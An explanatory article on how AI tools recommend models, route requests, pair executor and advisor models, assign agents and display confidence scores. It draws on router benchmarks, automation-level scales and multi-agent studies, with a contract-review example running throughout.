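# Should tools recommend which AI to use, assign agents automatically and show confidence scores?

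## What these tools do and what is disputed

Software increasingly helps people decide which artificial intelligence (AI) should do a piece of work. The choice is usually among models, which are trained AI systems such as a particular version of GPT or Claude. One product may offer several models at different speeds and prices. Some tools recommend a model. Others choose one and run it without asking the user, or set two models to work on the same task. Some attach a confidence score, a number or phrase indicating how likely a recommendation or an answer is to be right. Critics object that such tools take a choice away from people or turn it into a formality. Defenders think that most people are badly placed to choose and better off with help.

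Choosing an AI has become harder in the past year or so. One Useful Thing's *A Guide to Which AI to Use in the Agentic Era*, written for general readers in 2026, explains that users once had to think only about the model. Now they must also consider the app and the "harness", the software that lets a model use tools and finish tasks with many steps. The same model behaves very differently in a chat window and in a harness that gives it a virtual computer. In the second setup the model is an agent, which means it works through a task in many steps with tools instead of answering once.

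### A contract and three models

Suppose the owner of a small firm must review a forty-page supply contract before she signs it. She uploads it to an AI tool, which lists three models. Model A is fast and cheap, Model C is slow and expensive, and Model B falls in between. The tool labels Model B "recommended" and shows "82% confident" next to the label.

The label is a recommendation, which she can accept or reject before anything happens. It comes from a router, the software that selects which model receives a request. If the router had sent the contract to Model B without waiting for her approval, that would have been automatic assignment.

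The tool could also have proposed a model pairing, in which two models take different roles in one task. *Advisor tool*, documentation from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a common form. A cheaper "executor" does the work and at some point calls a stronger "advisor", which reads the whole conversation and returns a plan or a correction. The executor then continues. For instance, Model A might read the forty pages and call Model C before it marks the review as finished. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the user can pick the advisor, but Claude decides when to call it.

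Copilot Fusion, a feature for programmers that GitHub (2026) released in October, asks the user only for an effort level. The software then follows one of three workflows, according to The Free Press Journal's *GitHub Launches Copilot Fusion, Claims To Offer Cheaper AI Coding*. It may give the task to a single model. It may run a cascade, in which a cheaper model drafts an answer and a stronger model takes over if the draft fails a quality check. Or it may have one model draft, a second review and the first revise. Model Council, a mode described in Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, leaves much more to the user. GPT and Claude each write a full report on the same question, the tool summarizes where they agree and differ, and the user picks one report or combines them.

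### Three meanings of "82%"

The owner cannot tell from her screen whether the 82% is the probability that Model B is the best of the three for her contract, that it will do the review properly, or that a particular answer it gives is right.

*RouteJudge* (2026), a research platform for testing routers, produces something like a confidence score for choosing one model over others. Several routers each pick one model from those that fit the user's budget, and the platform counts the votes. If nine of eleven routers picked Model B, its score would be 82%. That number measures agreement among routers, and routers built in similar ways could all make the same mistake. Even when the comparison is sound, the winning model may not be good. *RouteJudge* allows for this by showing users two anonymous answers before the votes and including "Both Bad" among the four verdicts they can give.

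A prediction of success is a different quantity. Here 82% would mean that Model B would properly review about 82 out of a hundred contracts like this one. Much depends on what counts as "like this one", since a success rate over all legal documents may be a poor guide to a long supply contract with unusual penalty clauses. The model most likely to succeed is also not necessarily the best one to use. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) presents a mathematical model of routing in which the net value of one attempt to the user is V × p − t, where V is the value of a finished task, p is the probability of success and t is the value lost by waiting. Suppose V is 1. If Model B succeeds with probability 0.82 and the owner loses 0.10 by waiting, an attempt is worth 0.72 to her. Model C might succeed with probability 0.90 but take so long that she loses 0.30, which leaves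 0.60 and makes Model B the better choice despite its lower reliability.

The last possibility is that the score rates a single answer, such as the statement that clause 14 caps the supplier's liability for late delivery. Such a score can only be given once the answer exists. Fusion's quality check makes this kind of judgement when it accepts or rejects a draft. The owner's 82% appeared before any model had read the contract for her, so it cannot have been about clause 14. She may still assume it applies to whatever Model B writes.

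That mistake could be expensive. Suppose the review contains twenty findings, each with an independent 82% chance of being right. The chance that all twenty are right is then about 2%. If 82% is instead the chance that the whole review is free of error, each finding has about a 99% chance of being right. The user would need a lawyer in the first case, but in the second a quick look at the most important clauses might be enough.

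Confusion about what a score refers to can also make people too suspicious. One Useful Thing describes the top models as remarkably close in overall capability. Where three models are nearly equal, an accurate score for "this is the best one" might be 35%, even if each of them would review the contract properly 95% of the time. A reader who took the 35% for a success rate would reject good help. Researchers call rejecting correct advice under-reliance and accepting wrong advice over-reliance. Even a score that readers interpret correctly can be inaccurate if it is poorly calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence does not match actual success.

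### How much the tool decides

Engineers graded such arrangements long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' AI agents by risk, traces the method to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who drew up a ten-level scale of automation for the remote control of undersea vehicles. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the scale in 2000. The levels below follow their version, with the contract as the example.

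| Level | What the computer does | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The owner finds a model by herself |
| 2 | Lists all the options | She sees a menu of every model |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | She sees three models out of twenty |
| 4 | Suggests one | Model B carries the label "recommended" |
| 5 | Acts on the suggestion if the person approves | Model B starts when she clicks "accept" |
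| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in a limited time | Model B starts in ten seconds unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Model B runs, and its name appears on the answer |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Model B runs, and she can look up its name |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | She learns the name only in cases that the software selects |
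| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person | A model runs, and she has no say and no notice |

The 2000 paper also applied the levels separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. This helps with tools that combine functions. A confidence score automates part of the analysis, a "recommended" label automates part of the selection, and automatic assignment automates both selection and execution.

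A plain model menu is at level 2. A tool can move up to level 3 while the user notices only the result, as in *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), a research system that lets a user give a direction such as "cheaper". A language model first narrows the options by marking each available model as acceptable or not. A second algorithm then chooses among the acceptable ones, learning from feedback which to try.

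The "recommended" label is level 4, or level 5 if accepting it starts the work. An "Auto" default is higher, and its exact level depends on the design of the screen. When GitHub (2026) brought automatic selection to Copilot's command-line tool in April, it let users see which model had run and switch to a specific one at any time, which is level 7. According to GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection*, users of Copilot Chat have to hover over a response to see the model's name, which is closer to level 8.

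An Auto-only product has no menu for choosing a model. GitHub Copilot's free and student plans have worked this way since June 2026, according to GitHub's *Changes to model selection for Free and Student plans* (2026). Techzine's *GitHub removes model selection in free Copilot* calls this "Insight, but no choice", because users can still see which model answered. *Microsoft 365 Copilot adds access to multiple AI models*, a guide from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, lists Outlook, Teams and Loop as "Automatic only".

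The scale puts both Auto and Auto-only at level 7 or 8 because it grades how the computer handles a decision and does not measure whether the person could have made the decision herself. Much of the dispute is about whether people can make that decision, so it makes sense to also ask whether each tool allows an override, meaning that a person can replace the tool's choice with their own.

A higher level of automation is not necessarily better or worse. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied the ten levels to tools in which people and software analyse data together, including some for selecting statistical models. It found only five of the levels in use, and the higher levels were less explored. At the highest level it found, the software acts and then informs the person. Commercial model pickers now run at about that level by default.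 The review recommends fitting the level to the task, the users and the circumstances.

Newer scales for AI agents measure how freely an agent works once it has started. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At the lowest, the user is an operator who directs the work. The next three roles are collaborator, consultant and approver. The agent consults an approver only in specified risky situations. These levels are separate from how much say the user has over which model is used. The owner could pick her model from a full menu and then let it work for an hour unsupervised, or have no say over the model and approve every step it takes.

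### The two cases

Defenders of these tools argue that most people know little about the options. The owner knows her supplier, but she has no particular reason to know how Model A and Model B differ on penalty clauses, and the list of models would probably change before she found out. An opinion article in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, argues that every extra model places a small, persistent demand on users' attention, because they must decide which one to use, adapt their prompts and keep track of subscriptions. This effort often cancels out the gains from choosing well. Even developers often choose a powerful model for a hard task and forget to switch back, according to Hari Pokhrel, an AT&T engineer cited by The Free Press Journal. Defenders can also cite GitHub's report that Fusion at its highest setting came within two points of Claude Code running Opus 5.5 on an index of coding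 ability, at about half the cost per task. Their case rests on the testable claim that routers choose better than the people they replace, counting the quality of the finished work as well as time and money.

Another argument for these features is legibility, meaning how easily a person can see what was chosen, what chose it and why. A menu without labels still has a default model, and few users could say why it is the default. A visible recommendation with a score at least lets people examine the tool's judgement. If the owner's firm recorded every review scored "82%" and how it turned out, an auditor could check whether about 82 in a hundred succeeded. Whether this works in practice depends on how well scores match outcomes and whether anyone uses them to decide what to check.

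Critics doubt that people still make the choice themselves when a tool recommends an option. If nearly everyone clicks "accept", a tool at level 5 does in effect what a tool at level 7 does, except that the click makes the owner look responsible for the outcome. A confidence score may make this worse, since "82%" sounds like a measurement even when it isn't one. Experiments can test both worries by measuring how often people reject wrong recommendations compared with right ones, and whether they let more errors through when they see a score.

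Another objection is that a router may not serve the user's interests. Mint's article warns that users could end up trusting a broker instead of choosing a model, and that routing may put cost ahead of quality. Mahmood shows how this can happen without bad faith. Suppose a provider offers only Models A and B for a flat monthly fee. Model A succeeds half the time and costs the provider 0.05 in computing per attempt, or 0.10 per success. Model B succeeds 82% of the time and costs 0.20 per attempt, or about 0.24 per success. If the owner values her waiting time at 0.08 per attempt with Model A and 0.10 with Model B, each finished review takes 0.16 worth of her time with Model A but only about 0.12 with Model B. Either model is still worth using, so she keeps trying whichever one she gets, and the provider saves money by giving her Model A. Mahmood's proof covers one provider and one user who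 knows the routing policy in advance, which real users seldom do. It establishes that the conflict is possible, but data would be needed to determine how often deployed routers favor the provider in this way.

Some critics would accept automatic routing under certain conditions. Eisele (2026), in *Automatic Model Routing and Why I Want a Say*, welcomes the convenience but wants to see and influence the decision, especially when an investigation gets stuck. A cheaper model may save nothing if the developer has to explain the problem to it three times, so he would compare the cost of reaching a change he can accept. He also wants to trace what the assistant read and which claims it checked. Current products do not always allow this. For example, when the newest Opus model advises an executor model in Anthropic's pairing, the executor receives the advice in plain text, but the developer receives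 it encrypted and cannot read it.

Better routers would not satisfy other critics, who hold that people should be able to decide which AI handles their work, even if they sometimes decide badly, much as they may choose their own lawyer. Accuracy figures cannot refute this view, but it still matters what people used the model menu for when they had it, and whether those who lost it wanted it back.

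## How a tool picks a model or a pair of models

The problem is older than language models. In "The Algorithm Selection Problem" (1976), John Rice considered cases where several algorithms can solve the same kind of problem but none is always best. He proposed measuring some features of the problem, predicting from them how well each algorithm would do, and running the most promising one. Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues (2026), in *Routeability Before Routing*, place today's routers in this tradition but call the analogy incomplete. Classical selectors usually had stable features and performance records. A router for language models has to work from the meaning of a text, often finds many models tied for the best score, and can perform well or badly depending on which models it can choose from.

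### From a request to a score

A router first turns the request into numbers. Most routers use an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers in which texts with similar meanings get similar values. People cannot read an embedding, so some designs use named features instead. *LLMRank* (Agrawal and Gupta, 2025) extracts features such as the type of task, its difficulty and the expected form of the answer. *RouteAlign* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model to give each request weights on ten capabilities and one of four difficulty levels. The owner's supply contract might be rated 50% domain knowledge, 30% reasoning and 20% synthesis of complex information, at difficulty level 3. RouteAlign also removes models that cannot do the job, for example because they cannot process forty pages.

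The second step is to predict how likely each model is to succeed. The simplest method is to look up the most similar past requests. The router stores past requests along with how every model did on each. It finds, say, the 100 whose embeddings are closest to the contract's and counts each model's successes. If Model B handled 84 of them properly, its predicted chance of success is 0.84. The router also uses these 100 records to estimate what Model B will cost.

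Learned routers replace the lookup with a trained predictor. Some are classifiers that output the name of a model. Others estimate each model's chance of success, so the operator can later change how much cost matters without retraining the router.

Both approaches normally need an answer key to show which models got an old request right. RouteLLM, a 2024 project, instead learned to choose between models from data on which of two answers people preferred. It still performed nearly as well as a newer router that Zhao and colleagues tested against it in November 2026, on ten datasets with 13 models. The new router gained 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points, depending on how they averaged, at about 1% more cost.

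FrugalGPT, from 2023, is the best-known early cascade. A cascade lets the software judge an actual answer before deciding whether to use a more expensive model. But a hard request takes several calls, and the software can accept a bad answer if it estimates quality poorly.

A router that chooses in advance finishes with simple arithmetic. It calculates

score = predicted success − w × cost

for each model and takes the highest. The weight w says how much predicted success the router will give up to save a unit of money.

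### What the weight on cost decides

Suppose the owner tries a second tool, whose menu runs from the most expensive model to the cheapest, so that Model A is now the expensive one. It makes these predictions for her contract:

| | Predicted success | Cost in cents | Score at w = 0.01 | Score at w = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Model B | 0.84 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
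| Model C | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.599 |

Model B scores higher when w = 0.01 (0.82 to 0.80), but Model A scores higher when w = 0.005 (0.85 to 0.83). The contract and the models are the same in both cases, so the "best" model depends on w, which the owner will rarely see.

Dividing 1 by w gives the value, in cents, that the formula assigns to a successful review. At w = 0.01 a successful review is worth one dollar, and at w = 0.005 it is worth two. The models' ranking changes at about $1.33. An owner who could lose thousands over a badly drafted penalty clause should want Model A, and she would probably be surprised to learn that "recommended" assumed a successful review was worth only a dollar to her. A provider that pays for the computing also has its own reasons to set w high.

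Agrawal and Gupta show how much the weight on cost can change an actual router's results. They trained LLMRank at three weights and ran each version on 5,193 prompts, with a pool of 11 models that are now old. With no penalty for cost, average quality was 0.843 and the total bill was $5.78. A "balanced" version scored 0.794 for $1.41, and a version that put cost first scored 0.743 for $0.83. Sending everything to GPT-4, the strongest model in the pool, would have scored 0.812 for $17.24, so the router with no cost penalty was both better and cheaper. The label "balanced" doesn't make clear how heavily that version penalized cost. Its weight was 1,000 per dollar, which values a correct answer at a tenth of a cent.

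A small prediction error can reverse the order just as easily. At w = 0.01, Model B leads by two points. If its real chance of success is 0.81 instead of 0.84, Model A should have won by 0.80 to 0.79. Errors of that size are normal, because an estimate from 100 past requests has a standard error of nearly four points, even if all 100 resemble the contract perfectly. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes the same weakness. Routers learn to predict a score for each model, but they then have to choose between models with nearly equal scores, and slight errors change which one they pick.

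### How good routers are

Complicated predictors do not seem to be much better than simple ones. Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, compared them on ten sets of text requests, scoring each router on the quality it achieved across the whole range of costs. Random choice scored 40.4 and a perfect router 64.9. Looking up the 100 nearest examples scored 52.7, against 51.8 for a graph neural network and 50.2 and 47.3 for two designs based on attention, the mechanism inside language models. A linear model scored slightly higher than all four, at 53.1. The lookup was about 13 times faster than the graph and attention designs, and it lost the least accuracy when the test requests came from a different dataset than the examples.

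In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison of 21 methods on five benchmarks. The five best methods differed by only 0.22 points on average, and nearest-neighbour lookup came second overall. The best routers were between 11 and 29 points behind a perfect router, which would see every model's answer first and then pick a correct one if there was any.

The distance looks similar in *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested routers on 20 small models and 15 datasets. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores:

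| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8 |
| One model for everything (the best one) | 68.0 |
| Best router | 71.9 |
| The best model for each dataset | 73.1 |
| Perfect router | 91.6 |

The best router therefore scored about four points higher than a user would get by always using one good model. One of the five routers in this test scored 61.3, which is worse than not routing.

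Routers mostly learn which models are good in general, or good at broad subjects such as mathematics and code. They do badly on requests that only a few models can handle. When at most three of the 20 small models answered a question correctly, the best router in *LLMRouterBench* chose one of the correct models only about a quarter of the time. Lu, Zhang and colleagues found that such requests accounted for between 53% and 81% of the gap between existing routers and a perfect one. They then gave eight routers over ten times as much training data, a larger text encoder and more thorough training. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points but was still 13 points below that of a perfect router. The text of a request apparently reveals little about which particular model will fail on it.

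Luck probably explains only a small part of the distance to the perfect router. A model that gets a question wrong once might get it right on a second try, and the perfect router's score includes every lucky correct answer. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) raises the possibility that luck affected its own result, in which no router beat the best single model on unfamiliar requests when cost did not count. But when Lu, Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers per model and took the majority result, about 93% of the distance remained.

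The case for routing is stronger when cost matters. In a second test with 13 leading models, Li and colleagues found that the best router could beat GPT-5, the strongest model in the pool, by about 4%, or match it at up to 32% lower cost. Other routers did not manage this. FrugalGPT had difficulty saving money without losing accuracy, and the commercial router OpenRouter scored 25% below GPT-5, though it chose from its own list of models.

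### Commercial routers against a coin

Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, gave six commercial routers a more demanding test. They ran 14 settings of these routers on 800 questions in eight categories, from coding to office work. They compared each setting with a random choice between Gemini 3.7 Flash, which is cheap, and Opus 5, which is expensive, with the odds set so that the average cost matched the router's. A router that can predict at all which questions need the expensive model should beat this random choice.

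The routers were all less accurate, by between 1 and 10.5 points, and the difference was statistically significant in 13 of the 14 settings. The exception was a router that the researchers had fitted on their own training data.

The lists of models that the routers choose from explain much of this result. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored only 1.6 points below Opus 5 at about 4% of the cost, while most of the commercial routers spread questions over many models that were worse value than either. Wang and colleagues calculated that even a router with perfect information about each question's difficulty would gain at most one point from having more than two models. They also built a router whose choices did depend on difficulty, and it was no more accurate than a coin flip between the two models, so routing adds little once the two models are well chosen.

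The usual way of testing routers also rewards behavior that users might not like. Suppose a strong model succeeds on 98% of easy requests, 75% of moderately hard ones and 6% of the hardest, while a weak model succeeds on 95%, 40% and 2%. A router designed to get the most correct answers per dollar will use the strong model for the moderately hard requests, where it helps most, and leave the hardest to the weak model. It will also tend to use the strong model where answers are short, because short answers cost less, and five of the 14 commercial settings showed this pattern. A hard request that needs a long answer, such as a review of a forty-page contract, is therefore more likely to go to the weak model.

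Wang and colleagues prefer to send the hardest requests to the strongest model, even when it will probably fail. They present this as a judgement about what users want, and say readers who disagree can skip the correction. Their preference seems right for the contract, since a failed review by a strong model may still catch more bad clauses than one by a weak model, and right-or-wrong scoring doesn't measure that difference.

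These results do not quite contradict the savings in *LLMRouterBench*, because the successful routers there learned from the same datasets that supplied their test questions, while most of the commercial routers had no such training. A firm with thousands of graded examples of its own work might do better than the coin toss. But an ordinary user of an off-the-shelf router is closer to the situation that Wang and colleagues tested, although they used single English questions from benchmarks, not real conversations.

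### Routers that send everything to one model

In *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) gave routers a choice of 11 models and varied the budget per request. As the budget grew, several routers sent nearly every request to GPT-4, the most expensive model. A perfect router that settled ties in favor of the cheaper model would have used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of requests. On 95% of requests, models with different prices did equally well, so routers could almost always overpay.

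One explanation is that small prediction errors make routers favour the strongest model when scores are nearly tied. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* repeats this explanation from an earlier version of this research, and Lai and colleagues have since tested it. When they added random noise to the scores, the expensive model won half of the ties. When they added a small fixed bonus for models that are stronger in general, it won 79%. They found a similar bonus in trained routers. In one router, the expensive model won 98% of ties, but this fell to about half when the researchers removed each model's average score and left only what the router had predicted from the request itself. A "recommended" label on the most expensive model may therefore reflect its general record more than its suitability for the contract.

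The opposite also happened in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), where three versions of a router learned to pick the smallest model almost every time. That model was the right label for 79% of the test requests, so a router that always picked it would score 79% for accuracy. But on medical exam questions, the models the router picked got 39% right, while perfect choices among the same models would have got about 83%. A user who saw only the router's accuracy would not have known about this gap.

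### Whether there is anything to gain

Nearly all of these tests count answers as right or wrong. According to *RouteJudge*, the platform where users vote between two anonymous answers, this leaves out what people want. In translation, tutoring or creative writing, several answers can be valid, and users differ over length, tone, detail and how long they will wait. A router could pick the model that scores best on the benchmark every time and still give people answers they like less.

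The objection is reasonable, but we can't yet tell from the platform's data how much it matters. Its ranking of 19 routers in June 2026 was based on 109 votes, and two versions of RouteLLM came first and sixteenth. Users also compare only the two models that received the most votes from the routers, so a router gets no credit if it is the only one to pick an unusual and better model. Preference is also a doubtful guide for some work, since the owner might well prefer a clearly written review that misses a problem in clause 14.

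Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues propose first checking whether routing can help at all with a given list of models and kind of request. Their audit starts from a table of every model's score on every request. It measures how far the best single model falls short of a perfect router, how many models tie for the best score on each request, and whether simple routers score any higher than the best single model.

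They ran it on four benchmarks with 66 models. A perfect router would have scored about 20 points higher than the best single model on both GPQA, which has science questions, and Omni-MATH, which has mathematics problems. A simple router closed about 8% of that gap on Omni-MATH, but the gain was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. On GPQA and the other two benchmarks, the simple router did worse than using one model for everything. Ties may partly explain the difference between GPQA and Omni-MATH. On a typical GPQA question, 55% of the models shared the top score, and only about 1% of GPQA questions had a single best model, compared with 8% on Omni-MATH.

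The same audit gives a reason not to rely on nearest-neighbour lookup for every task. On 12 further tasks, the lookup beat the best single model on only three, while a linear predictor beat it on nine.

Ties also make it odd to call any model "the best". If 36 models would review the contract equally well, a tool can reasonably recommend any one of them, but it has no basis for ranking that one above the other 35.

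The audit's main weakness is that it can't start until someone has run and graded every model. A change in the list of models also requires a new audit. For the owner's firm, this would mean putting a sample of old contracts through each model and paying a lawyer to mark the results. That is a lot of work for one contract, though perhaps not for a firm that reviews hundreds a year. The audit might also show that the firm should use one model instead of routing.

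### Two models on one task

If the text of a request doesn't give enough information to predict which model will fail, a tool can wait to choose until a model has started work. Lu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that better routing may need evidence from that work, such as part of an answer. A model pairing can use this evidence because the second model sees the first model's progress.

Anthropic's advisor tool, released in April 2026, is a pairing of this kind. In Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), the driver is a cheaper model, Sonnet or Haiku, which consults Opus when it reaches a decision it cannot reasonably make. Opus replies with a short text, typically 400 to 700 tokens (words or parts of words), or signals the driver to stop. Opus never uses tools or writes anything for the user. This pairing reverses a more common arrangement, in which a large model divides up the work and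 hands the pieces to smaller ones.

Developers pay the higher rate only for the tokens the advisor handles, and they can cap the number of consultations. They save money because the driver produces most of the text. The saving is likely to be smaller for a task like the contract, where the advisor may have to read a lot before giving brief advice.

Anthropic reports that on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 programming problems in nine languages, Sonnet with Opus as its advisor solved 2.7 percentage points more of the problems than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task. The advisor may not account for all of the difference, because Sonnet alone ran with its "thinking" mode on, while the pair ran with it off and with a special prompt for coding. Less thinking uses fewer tokens, so turning it off could explain part of the lower cost.

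Haiku's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, more than doubled from 19.7% alone to 41.2% with Opus as its advisor. Thinking was off in both cases, and neither used the special prompt. The pair still scored 29% below Sonnet alone, but it cost 85% less per task. Whether that is a good trade again depends on the weight given to cost.

A tool that recommends such a pair doesn't show how well each model does alone. The owner would need to know this because the stronger model by itself may be better value for an important contract. Anthropic recommends that developers compare Sonnet alone, Opus alone and the pair on their own tasks.

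She would also need to know how often the driver consults the advisor when it should. Suppose Model B drives and Model A advises. On its own, Model B fails on 16 contracts in 100. If it consults Model A on half of those, and the advice rescues half of that group, the pair succeeds on 88. If it never consults Model A on those contracts, the pair succeeds on 84, the same as Model B alone. She can't tell which will happen from the predicted success of each model separately.

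A router that looks up how models performed on the most similar past tasks will also have far fewer records for any particular pair than for a single model, so its predictions for pairs deserve less trust. Three models allow six combinations of driver and advisor, and twenty allow 380. Settings such as the thinking mode and the cap on consultations multiply these numbers.

### What a recommendation could show

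The second tool already has the numbers that the owner needs. Next to "recommended", it could display something like this:

| | Predicted success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended: Model B | 84% | 2 cents |
| Runner-up: Model A | 90% | 10 cents |
| Third: Model C | 60% | 0.2 cents |

Below the table, the tool could show what the weight means: "Model B leads by 0.02 if a correct review is worth $1 to you. Above $1.33, Model A leads." The owner can see that her contract is worth more than that without understanding routing. If she could enter her own figure, the tool could reorder the models immediately, provided its router predicts success and cost separately.

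The tool needs to show an error estimate beside the margin. A lead of 0.02 with an uncertainty of 0.04 is close to a tie, and the tool could show "no clear difference" instead of recommending either model. Li suggests that a nearest-neighbour router also warn users when even the closest past requests are unusually far from the new one, or when the best model varies among those requests. Both warnings take little computation. For a pair, the display would also need each model's result alone and the share of similar tasks on which the driver asked for advice.

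## How a tool assigns agents to tasks

A tool that assigns agents makes choices until the work ends, while a tool that recommends a model or a pair makes one choice before the work starts. The assigning tool splits the task into parts, gives each part to an agent, picks the model that each agent runs on, and collects the results. If something goes wrong, it may move a part to another agent. Agents edit files, run programs and send messages, so a bad assignment can do damage before anyone reads the output.

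In *AI agents are changing how companies choose which AI model does the work*, a 2026 Business Standard article, Shivam distinguishes routers from orchestrators. Orchestrators decide which agent acts next, how work passes between agents and when the task is finished.

### From a request to a finished change

Suppose a developer at the owner's firm finds that its online shop takes a discount off twice if a customer edits an order. He asks a coding tool to fix the bug. The tool starts an agent instead of just writing an answer. It splits the job into finding the cause, changing the code and testing the change, and gives each part to a separate agent. As in one of Shivam's examples, a strong model reads the code and a smaller one makes the change.

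The second agent edits a file. The third adds a test and runs all the tests, and one test fails. The tool then assigns the repair to the stronger model, which edits the file again, and this time the tests pass. The tool reports that the job is finished, and the developer decides whether to release the change to customers.

Suppose the tool also requires approval before it changes a file or runs a command, and lists its agents and their models in an activity log.

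| What the tool does | Choices | Can the developer see it? | Can he stop it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts an agent | 1 | Yes | No, but he can cancel |
| Splits the job into three parts | 1 | In the log | No |
| Picks an agent for each part | 3 | In the log | No |
| Picks a model for each agent | 3 | In the log | No |
| Writes instructions for each agent | 3 | No | No |
| Edits a file, adds a test, runs the tests | 3 | Yes | Yes |
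| Moves the repair to a stronger model | 1 | In the log | No |
| Edits the file again, reruns the tests | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Declares the job finished | 1 | Yes | No, but he can reject the result |

The tool makes 18 choices and prompts the developer about five, all of which are actions. It doesn't prompt him about any of the 11 choices that divide the job and assign the parts. He can refuse an edit to the pricing file, but he has no chance to object to a cheap model making it.

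### Changing the assignment during the work

A router that reassigns a repair after a failed test can use the test result, which a router choosing in advance does not have. Shivam describes NVIDIA's NeMo Switchyard, a router that can pick a new model at each step based on errors and test results. NVIDIA reports that Switchyard kept the accuracy of a leading model at about a third of the cost of using Claude Opus 4.8 for everything. The saving can disappear if a small model fails several times before the router switches to a stronger one.

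*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, lists other reasons to reassign work. The user may change the request, an outside service may go down, or a more urgent job may arrive. An agent may also exceed its budget, fail a check or stop responding. The paper proposes that the software may reassign a failed step automatically if the step can be undone, but should stop or call a person if it can't be undone and the stakes are high. By that rule, the tool was right to move the repair without asking, since the developer can discard an edit. It should not retry on its own after sending wrong refunds to 400 customers.

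Reassignment can also go on for too long. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a task may pass back and forth between agents that are barely able to do it, and suggest waiting periods or rising fees to prevent this.

### Whether the task needs an agent

A tool first has to choose whether to use an agent at all, since agents are slow and often unnecessary. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent Routing from Early Experience*, built a router to make this choice. They ran a plain model and an agent on 87 questions and stored both answers and the time each took, but not which answers were right. For each new question, a language model used similar stored cases and a fixed set of criteria to choose between the plain model and the agent.

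| | Stored questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 52.8% correct, 4 seconds | 64%, 5 seconds |
| Agent | 77%, 265 seconds | 87%, 232 seconds |
| Router | 71.3%, 102 seconds | 77%, 92 seconds |

The first column overstates the router's performance, because the router could look up the questions it was answering. The second column is closer to real use. Choosing at random, weighted to take the same average time, would have got about 73% of the new questions right, about four points less than the router. On a benchmark this small, that difference could be luck. The models are also old, though the choice may still be about as hard. GPT-5, the best of 14 models at making that choice, scored 0.83 out of 1 on the stored questions and 0.61 on new ones.

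### When several agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of how to arrange agents. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and the software joined their outputs without checking them. In the second, a coordinator divided the work and checked the results. In the third, the agents debated as equals. The fourth combined a coordinator with some debate. The tests used up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for 260 combinations in all. Teams and single agents had the same tools and total budget, so a team could not win just by doing more work.

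The last column gives relative changes, so +81% on the first line means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Type of task | Success of one agent | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% working separately, −19% with a coordinator |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
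| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

Across all of them, the average effect of using a team was close to zero (−0.3%).

Records of individual runs suggest why the effect varied so much. When the task was to analyse a merger, a single agent searched the news and then company filings, and covered neither well. A team split the news, the filings and the effects on operations among three agents working at the same time, and a coordinator combined their findings. When the task was to build a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall in three steps. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, which was quick to look up, and another to check materials that every agent could already see. Only the third agent did useful work, and the messages between the agents used up the budget.

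Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The table supports this only loosely. Debating agents did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, even though the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. A team with a coordinator did worse than a single agent on command-line tasks, where the single agent succeeded only 34% of the time. The statistical term behind the threshold also weakened when the researchers accounted for having only six benchmarks, and they describe it as a pattern in one direction, not a confirmed effect. A tool could still use the 45% threshold as a reason to try one agent first. Splitting the discount bug three ways may well have been a mistake, since every kind of team did slightly worse than one agent at fixing bugs.

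The study's most encouraging result for automatic assignment is a formula that predicts performance from features such as the number of tools, the model's general ability and how well one agent does alone. It identified the best of the five arrangements for 87% of the combinations that the researchers had held back, compared with 54% for a formula using only the model's ability and 20% for random choice. But the held-back combinations came from the same six benchmarks. The formula explained only 37% of the variation in scores, and it predicted success rates poorly on a new benchmark. It also requires one agent's success rate, which a firm can learn only by running one agent on a sample of its own work. The two software benchmarks used just 20 tasks each.

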